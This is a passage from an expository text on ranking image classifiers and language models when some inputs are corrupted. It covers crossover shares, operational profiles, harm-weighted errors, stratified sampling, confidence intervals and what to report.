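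Training aimed at corruption can also move a model off the line relating clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy. Ten adversarially trained models ranked in the same order on shifted images as on ordinary ones, and the best of them was the adaptive smoothing model from Bai and colleagues. Li and colleagues list it at 95.23% on ordinary images and 79.09% on shifted ones. A model that Kireev and colleagues trained to resist corruptions scored 94.75% and 80.39% in the same tests, so it moves ahead once 27% of the images are shifted. Half of the shifted score comes from corruptions and half from new collections of photographs.

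For recent image models trained on web data, the clearest evidence here is still the comparison in the DINOv3 results. The τ between clean and corrupted rankings was 0 for four strong models and about 0.5 for nine, far less agreement than Miller and colleagues' fits might suggest. Differences in the models' training data and methods could contribute, as could the small gaps between the four, which were within two points of each other on clean images.

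### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy on adversarial inputs, even for adversarially trained models. Among such models on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between clean accuracy and attacked accuracy on shifted images. Attacked accuracy on ordinary images was a much better predictor, with an *R*² of 0.98 for attacked accuracy on corrupted images and 0.99 for attacked accuracy on newly collected images.

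The relationship was weaker when the type of attack changed. For models trained to withstand small changes in colour values, *R*² was 0.98 for larger changes of the same kind, but only 0.10 for an attack that slightly bends the image. A model ranking based on one type of attack can therefore be almost useless for predicting the ranking under another.

Some individual models' rankings also changed a lot. One model ranked 22nd under the familiar attack on ordinary images but 57th in the overall ranking for shifted images and unfamiliar attacks. Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy under attack by 46 points, compared with an average of 9 points across all the models. Another model rose from 70th to 3rd because it was unusually robust to unfamiliar attacks.

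### Predicting accuracy without labels

An operator may have many real inputs but no labels for them. *ODP-Bench* compares ten methods of predicting which models will do best on such inputs, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled clean data to choose a confidence threshold for each model, then predicts that the model's accuracy on new inputs will equal the fraction on which its confidence is above that threshold. Agreement instead uses how often different models give the same answer. For each dataset, the benchmark reports Spearman's ρ between the predictions and the models' actual accuracies.

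| Dataset | Type of shift | ρ, ATC | ρ, Agreement | Methods with ρ above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Reversed shortcut | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
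| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The best methods for predicting accuracy do well on most corruptions but fail on the same kinds of data that make clean accuracy unreliable. In CelebA, for example, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women. Models learn to use this as a shortcut and are then confidently wrong about blond men, so a method that relies on a model's confidence can't detect the mistake. Another method's predictions also became less accurate as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe.

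None of the ten methods uses clean accuracy as its prediction, so these figures don't show how much the methods would add to a clean benchmark. A high ρ over a hundred models, like a high *R*², can also come mostly from separating good models from bad ones, even if the best few are in the wrong order.

### Checks before relying on a clean benchmark

The quickest way to check whether the clean leader will stay ahead requires no corrupted data. By the crossover formula, if A leads B by *g* points on clean inputs, B can overtake it only by leading by more than *g*(1 − α)/α points on corrupted inputs. At a corrupted share of 5%, B must lead by more than 19 points on corrupted inputs to overcome a one-point clean lead. Gaussian noise produced such a gap between RegNet and SqueezeNet, but it would be surprising between two similar models under light blur. If the required gap is implausible for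 every rival, the clean leader is a safe choice.

Otherwise, one should test the leading candidates on labelled examples of the corruptions expected in use. Since the choice is only among those candidates, their order is more useful than a correlation across hundreds of other models. Results for each type of corruption are more useful than a single average. If labels aren't available, ATC or Agreement can help identify models that are much worse than the rest, but one shouldn't use them to choose between models with similar accuracy.

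Knowing how each candidate was trained also helps, because a trend among models trained on the same data may not apply to one trained on extra web data or trained to handle noise. For people training their own models, it also helps to repeat the training with different random seeds, since a single run could be unusually good or bad on the new inputs.

The clean test set may need checking for near-duplicates of training inputs. Photographs from the same burst, or patches from the same slide, should stay together in either the training set or the test set. One can check for a shortcut by collecting examples in which the suspected clue points to the wrong answer, such as cows on a beach, and seeing whether the model with the highest clean accuracy still does well.

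## Choosing the mix and sampling it

When no model is best on both clean and corrupted inputs, the evaluator has to decide how much each kind should count. Someone choosing a model for a particular use can start with how often each kind occurs there.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before image classifiers were common. Nobody can test a telephone switch on every possible input, so testers have to choose among them. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, advise choosing test cases in proportion to how often each input occurs in use. They call the inputs and their relative frequencies the program's *operational profile*. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues, who wanted reliability measurements to reflect realistic use.

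Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives an example adapted from a call-forwarding product at AT&T. The testers had 500 test cases to allocate and gave 85 of them (17%) to processing fax calls. Allocating tests this way is a poor method for finding as many faults as possible, but many faults hardly matter to users. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an older finding that about a third of the bugs in some software would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to show up.

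Musa says finding the frequencies is usually not difficult, because a company's business staff often have the data. Shukla, Carrington and Strooper, in *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components*, call it a "crucial and difficult" part of assessing reliability. They are probably closer to the truth for corrupted inputs, because business records may show how many photographs an app receives but not how many are blurred.

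Someone has to look at a random sample of the inputs to estimate what share are corrupted. This takes less work than building a test set, because they only have to judge whether each input is corrupted, not find its correct answer. If 18 of 300 sampled photographs are blurred, the estimated corrupted share is 6%, with a *standard error* (the typical size of the error due to chance in the sample) of about 1.4 percentage points.

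Musa also argues that a profile with errors in it is far better than none. The crossover formula can help check this in a particular case. If two models tie at a corrupted share of 40%, the choice between them is the same whether the true share is 4% or 8%. If they tie at 6%, the sample of 300 is too small to show which one to choose.

### Small cells instead of two kinds

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the operational profile to image classifiers and other neural networks. They divide the possible inputs into many small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs will fall in it and what fraction of those inputs the model gets wrong. The overall error rate is the sum of these fractions, weighted by the frequencies. Small cells allow for differences among inputs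 of the same broad kind, such as blurred photographs.

Their main example uses points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They measured the smallest distance between points of different classes and made the cells slightly narrower than that, so that every point in a cell should have the same correct answer. This gave 62,500 cells. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the positions of the known data points, then tested the model on random points within each cell. If a cell contained no data points, they took the model's most common answer there as correct. If it contained points from both classes, they cautiously assumed the model was always wrong there.

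The model's error rate was 0.30% when all the cells counted equally and 0.49% when each cell was weighted by its estimated frequency. Its mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. On a second set of points, spread more evenly over the square, the weights made almost no difference (0.80% and 0.83%).

Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty in the overall error rate, which combines the uncertainty in the frequencies with that in each cell's error rate. The formula assumes that all these estimates are independent, which can't be quite right because the frequencies must add up to 1. The published upper bound for the main example, 0.4899%, also looks too close to the estimate of 0.4891%. It equals the estimate plus about 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance.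 Either the listed number is a standard deviation, or the bound should be about 0.88%.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test every cell for real photographs. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common cells until they cover, say, 99% of expected inputs, and assuming that the model fails on the rest. This adds at most one percentage point to the estimated error rate. The same precaution works with broad kinds of corruption. If 1% of a user's photographs have a type of damage that the test left out, a model that fails on all of them would score one percentage point lower than if it got them all right.

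The method also needs data that represents future use. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often collect training data with equal numbers from each category, regardless of how often each category occurs in practice. The profile can also change after a system goes into use. Zhao and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe with a fixed probability distribution.

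### When the share is uncertain

In the earlier invented example, model A gets 92% of clean inputs and 60% of corrupted inputs right, model B gets 90% and 75%, and they tie when 11.8% of inputs are corrupted. Suppose an archive receives the same number of pages each month. In 70% of months, 5% of the pages are damaged. The other 30% of months are damp, and 20% of the pages are damaged.

The average share is 9.5%, and no further calculation is needed to find the model with the higher average accuracy. Because the score changes linearly with the share, its average over the possible shares equals the score at the average share:

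$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_f(\alpha)\big] = S_f\big(\mathbb{E}[\alpha]\big)$$

The average share, 9.5%, is below the crossover, so A is better on average, with 89.0% to B's 88.6%. The spread of the share around 9.5% does not affect these averages.

A cautious archivist might instead choose the model whose worst monthly score is higher. In damp months A scores 85.6% and B scores 87.0%, so the archivist would choose B, even if only one month in a hundred were damp, because this rule doesn't take into account how likely each share of corrupted inputs is. When both models do worse on corrupted inputs, as here, the choice depends only on the highest possible share.

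A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest *regret*, which is how far the chosen model falls short of the one that would have been best. A's largest regret is 1.4 points, in damp months, and B's is 1.15 points, in dry ones, so this rule also selects B, but narrowly. If damp months had 15% damaged pages instead of 20%, A's largest regret would be 0.55 points and the rule would select A, while the worst-case rule would still select B. With two models, minimising the largest regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range of shares with the crossover share.

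If the archive can tell at the start of a month how damp the paper is, it can use A in dry months and B in damp ones, for an average of 89.4%. The average share is the right guide only when the archive has to use the same model throughout.

The average share of damaged pages also isn't enough if accuracy on those pages changes with their number. If damp months bring worse damage as well as more of it, the archive should calculate each month's score separately and average the results. Monthly scores are also needed when a target applies every month. If a contract requires at least 86% accuracy each month, A fails in damp months despite its higher average.

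### When some mistakes cost more

As in fraud detection, mistakes that do more harm should count for more. If a mistake on a corrupted input does *k* times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one, the corrupted inputs have an effective weight of

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\alpha k}{\alpha k + 1 - \alpha}$$

This weight replaces α in the score and in the comparison with the crossover share.

Suppose that a hospital uses one of the same two models to sort 2,000 referral letters, of which 100 are faint faxes. The faxes tend to be urgent, so the hospital judges a mistake on one to be five times as harmful as a mistake on a clear letter. (These numbers are invented too.)

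| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 1,900 clear letters | 152 | 190 |
| Mistakes on 100 faint faxes | 40 | 25 |
| All mistakes | 192 | 215 |
| Harm, with each fax mistake counted five times | 352 | 315 |

B does less harm than A, although it makes more mistakes. Faxes are 5% of the letters, but their effective weight is 500/2,400, or 20.8%, which is above the crossover. B is the better choice if a mistake on a fax is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a mistake on a clear letter, so the hospital doesn't need to know whether the ratio is four or six.

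The ratio can also be less than 1. If staff check every faint fax by hand, mistakes on faxes may do less harm than mistakes on clear letters, in which case accuracy on faxes should count for less than their share of the inputs.

Harm may depend on the mistake as well as the input. Zhao and colleagues note that a traffic-light classifier makes a safety-critical mistake if it labels a red light green, while other mistakes only affect its performance. Evaluators therefore need to count each type of mistake separately, because two models with the same accuracy could do very different amounts of harm. Musa and Ackerman similarly group software failures by severity, and Musa's test procedure adjusts the frequency of tests for critical operations.

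### Rare failures and averages

People often object to weighting by frequency because a model can fail badly on a rare kind of input and still have an excellent average. In the invented example below, 95% of photographs are clean, 4% are blurred and 1% have strong glare.

| Model | Clean (%) | Blurred (%) | Glare (%) | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 96 | 85 | 40 | 95.0 |
| E | 94 | 84 | 75 | 93.4 |
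| F | 90 | 80 | 78 | 89.5 |

D has the highest average although it gets most of the photographs with glare wrong. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of those errors. D is a bad choice for a driving system that has to work in glare at sunset.

One reply is that the average is fine but the weights are wrong. If a mistake under glare is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as any other, E does less harm than D. Weighting mistakes by harm keeps everything on one scale, but people may find it hard to agree on the ratio, especially if the harm is a death.

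A minimum standard avoids putting a number on the harm. The operator could require at least 70% accuracy on every kind of input, then choose the model with the best average among those that pass, which is E. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) supports this approach in a related setting, arguing that practical applications accept some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a required threshold. The operator must still judge where to set the threshold, and that choice can change which model wins. At 77%, E would fail and only F would pass.

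A *worst-group score* ranks each model by its accuracy on the kind of input it handles worst. F scores higher than E by this measure, 78% to 75%. But F is four points less accurate than E on both clean and blurred photographs, and three points more accurate only on the 1% of photographs with glare. It does less total harm than E only if a mistake under glare is more than 132 times as harmful as any other mistake. Worst-group scores make sense when each group is a set of people who deserve equally good service, however few they are. For types of image damage, a minimum standard usually seems more sensible.

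The worst-group score is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on each of 20 kinds of input and the test contains 50 examples of each. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will average about 69%, because some groups will score low by chance. A model tested on more or smaller groups will therefore tend to look worse even if it is just as accurate.

All three replies apply only to failures that somebody has thought to test for. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give an example in which a random sample usually missed the cases that mattered most. They trained two models on 2,000 randomly drawn examples to predict median house values for 20,640 small areas of California. Across all the areas, a linear model had a typical error of about $200,000 and a decision tree about $74,000. But in 75.3% of 50,000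 repetitions, each with a new sample, cross-validation (which tests a model on training examples held back in turn) selected whichever model was worse that time, more often than not the linear one.

A few unusual areas were responsible. The linear model predicted values in the negative millions of dollars for some of them, and a sample of 2,000 often contained none. The cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right when averaged over the repetitions, because the samples that contained such areas produced enormous errors. So an estimate can be correct on average and still give the wrong ranking most of the time. Binette and Reiter suggest oversampling the unusual areas and weighting the results accordingly.

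### Stating what the test should estimate

Binette and Reiter's general remedy is to define the *estimand*, the quantity that a test is meant to estimate, before choosing the test. They adapt the idea from guidelines for clinical trials. A full definition has four parts:

- the population of inputs that the result should apply to
- how the testers obtain the data and deal with problems such as missing labels
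- the measure applied to each input, such as whether the answer is right
- how the results combine into a summary, including any weights

They say a test causes a *rank reversal* if it puts two models in the wrong order for the chosen estimand. This definition is narrower than the sense of "reversal" in most of the examples so far, where each order was correct for its own mix.

One of Binette and Reiter's examples shows how an apparently fair sample can change the mix. Two programs had to sort 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each, by who was in them. Binette and Reiter scored the programs on every pair of photographs using F, which combines the fraction of claimed matches that are correct with the fraction of true matches found. On all 400 photographs, the better program scored 0.87 and the other 0.73. But when they calculated the scores from ten randomly chosen people, the worse program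 averaged 0.90 and ranked first 66% of the time.

Every person had the same chance of being in the sample, but the score is calculated from pairs of photographs. The share of pairs that show the same person is 2.3% with 40 people and 9.1% with ten. The smaller sample therefore has far fewer pairs of different people for each true match, so a program that often confuses people scores better on it than on the full set. A team that wanted to sort all 400 photographs would have chosen the wrong program, even though it picked the people at random and labelled every photograph correctly.

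In another example, the population itself is unclear. On a test of whether language models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Those figures put the crossover at 47% hard questions. An equal mix of easy and hard questions would put Mistral ahead by half a point, and a mix with 45% hard questions would put Llama ahead by about a third of a point. (Both are small, old models.)

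The second part of the definition also matters when inputs are corrupted. If labellers discard photographs they can't make out, the test measures accuracy on readable photographs. The corrupted share should then also be the share among readable photographs, which will be lower than among all the photographs users send. Binette and Reiter would state this restriction in the definition of the estimand rather than later as a caveat.

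### How many corrupted items to test

A random sample from real use has the right mix automatically, but it may contain too few corrupted inputs to measure accuracy on them. If 2% of inputs are corrupted, a test of 10,000 items contains about 200. With an accuracy of *r* on *n* items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 70% of 200 corrupted items right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 corrupted items. If 2% of inputs are corrupted, finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 105,000 inputs.

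*Stratified sampling* avoids this by drawing a chosen number of items from each kind separately. The tester measures clean accuracy on $n_0$ clean items and corrupted accuracy on $n_1$ corrupted ones, then puts both into the two-term score with whatever share applies in use. The variance of the result (the square of its standard error) is

$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{n_0} + \alpha^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n_1}$$

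where *c* is the clean accuracy. The share of corrupted items in the test no longer has to match α, and the same results can score any mix.

If α is known and only the overall score matters, the most precise test has numbers of clean and corrupted items in the ratio

$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{c(1-c)} \;:\; \alpha\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

With accuracies of 90% and 60% and a corrupted share of 2%, this means corrupting 3.2% of the test items. That is close to the natural share, because accuracy on 2% of the inputs has little effect on the overall score and so doesn't need to be measured very precisely. The best split changes if the share is uncertain. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for different splits of 10,000 items.

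| Corrupted items | Corrupted accuracy | Score at α = 2% | Score at α = 20% | Score at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.46 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.74 |
| 320 | 2.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| 2,000 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Increasing the number of corrupted test items from 200 to 2,000 barely changes the standard error if corrupted inputs make up 2% of the mix, but more than halves it if they make up 20%. Someone who is unsure of the share should therefore test many more corrupted inputs than the natural mix would supply. If the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, a test set with about 73% corrupted items would minimize the largest standard error.

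Software testers use a similar correction. Musa and Ackerman describe *testing compression*, in which testers avoid repeating cases that are unlikely to reveal new failures, so failures occur more often in testing than they would in use. In one project the compression factor was two, so the testers halved the failure rate to predict the rate in use. Dong and colleagues mention two studies that apply more elaborate sampling to neural networks. In one, Guerriero and colleagues look for inputs that the model is likely to get wrong but still produce an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

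Reweighting can't make up for the wrong kind of corrupted input. If the 2,000 items have artificial noise and the users' photographs are out of focus, no choice of α will give the right answer. If several types of damage are common, each needs its own sample so that users can adjust its weight separately. For example, a user who has the accuracy for each corruption type in ImageNet-C can replace its equal weights with different ones.

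### Comparing models on the same items

Testers usually run both models on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. Many items are easy for both models or hard for both and tell us nothing about which is better. Let *u* be the fraction of items that only the first model gets right and *v* the fraction that only the second gets right. The first model's lead is *u* − *v*, and its standard error is

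$$\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose models A and B took a test with 8,000 clean items and 2,000 corrupted ones. A alone was right on 5% of the clean items and B alone on 3%, so A leads by 2 points. On the corrupted items, A alone was right on 5% and B alone on 20%, so B leads by 15 points.

| | Lead (points) | Standard error, same items | Standard error, different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on clean items | 2 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
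| B on corrupted items | 15 | 1.07 | 1.46 |

If each model had taken its own separate test, the testers would have needed about twice as many items for the same precision.

These standard errors also give an interval for the crossover share. Write *g* for A's clean lead and *h* for B's corrupted lead, with standard errors $s_g$ and $s_h$. At a corrupted share α, B leads A overall by α*h* − (1 − α)*g*. The 95% interval contains every share at which this lead is too small to distinguish from zero:

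$$\big|\alpha h-(1-\alpha)g\big| \;\le\; 1.96\sqrt{\alpha^2 s_h^2+(1-\alpha)^2 s_g^2}$$

In the example, the estimated crossover is 11.8%, with an interval of 8.3% to 15.4%. A is the better choice if 5% of the inputs in use are corrupted, and B is better if 20% are. At 12%, the test doesn't show which model is better, but the choice matters little because their scores are nearly the same. With only 200 corrupted items out of 10,000, the interval would have been 7.5% to 20.0%.

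The interval can extend to zero. If A's clean lead were half a point with a standard error of 0.32, the test would be compatible with B also being better on clean inputs, and then there would be no crossover. Several of the smallest gaps in published rankings, such as those of a few tenths of a point between language models, are likely too small to rule this out.

Uncertainty about the share of corrupted inputs adds to the uncertainty about which model is better. At the 6% share estimated from 300 photographs, A leads by 0.98 points. The test items alone give this lead a standard error of 0.30 points. The estimated share has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and A's lead shrinks by 0.17 points for each percentage point of corrupted inputs, so the sample of photographs contributes a standard error of another 0.23 points. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of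 the two squares, or 0.38 points. A's lead is still more than twice that, so it probably isn't due to chance.

All these formulas assume that the test items are independent, but blurred and noisy copies of the same photograph aren't, and neither are patches from the same tissue slide. A *bootstrap* can allow for this. It builds thousands of new test sets by drawing at random from the original, with repeats, and recalculates the crossover share for each. Each draw should take a whole photograph with all its copies, or a whole slide, so that related items stay together.

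### Recent guidance on statistical error

Standard errors also depend on what the score is meant to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3, which is summarised in NIST's *New Report* (2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

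Someone choosing a model for future inputs needs to know its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all the questions users might ask. Testing on 200 corrupted questions gives an uncertain estimate of this for corrupted inputs, because 200 is a small sample of what users might ask. This holds even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, in which case its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error.

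Language models often give different answers to the same question. Running each question several times reduces the error caused by this inconsistency. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 70% of 200 corrupted questions right and that half of the variance comes from inconsistent answers. Running every question ten times would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.4 points. More runs could not reduce it below 2.3, so testers would need more questions to get a lower error.

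The split varies between tasks. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on individual questions about tables of data than on questions about whether an argument was logically valid, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Extra questions are therefore a better use of the testing budget than extra runs for the table task.

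NIST also tried a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averages do when its assumptions hold. On mixed test sets, however, giving each language model a single ability for all questions assumes that the better of two language models is better on both clean and corrupted questions. This rules out a crossover regardless of the data. Letting ability differ between clean and corrupted questions avoids the problem.

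*Measuring LLM Effectiveness* also recommends generalized linear models and criticises the usual standard errors for relying on large samples. This is a problem for rare corruptions, which may have few examples in the test set. If a model gets all 20 examples of a corruption right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

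Another NIST document, the draft AI 800-2, covers practices for automated tests of language models and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

### What to report

A single score for a mixed test can't be converted into the score for another mix, but the two accuracies behind it can. For A and B, a report could be as short as this:

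| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, 8,000 items (%) | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 90.0 ± 0.7 |
| Corrupted accuracy, 2,000 items (%) | 60.0 ± 2.1 | 75.0 ± 1.9 |
| Score at a corrupted share of 6% (%) | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| A's lead at that share (points) | 1.0 ± 0.7 | |
| Crossover share | 11.8% (8.3% to 15.4%) | |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the interval for A's lead accounts for uncertainty about the share of corrupted inputs. A reader who expects 3% or 30% of inputs to be corrupted can see which model to prefer.

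The report should also give the source and date of the 6% figure, the types and severities of damage in the corrupted items, the weight given to each type, and whether any mistakes counted more than others. If there are several types of damage, it should give the accuracy and number of items for each. With more than two models, the most important crossover shares are those at which the leader changes.

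Publishing the result for every item as well lets other people apply their own weights, compare models on the same items and calculate the standard error of the difference, which they can't do from the two accuracies alone.
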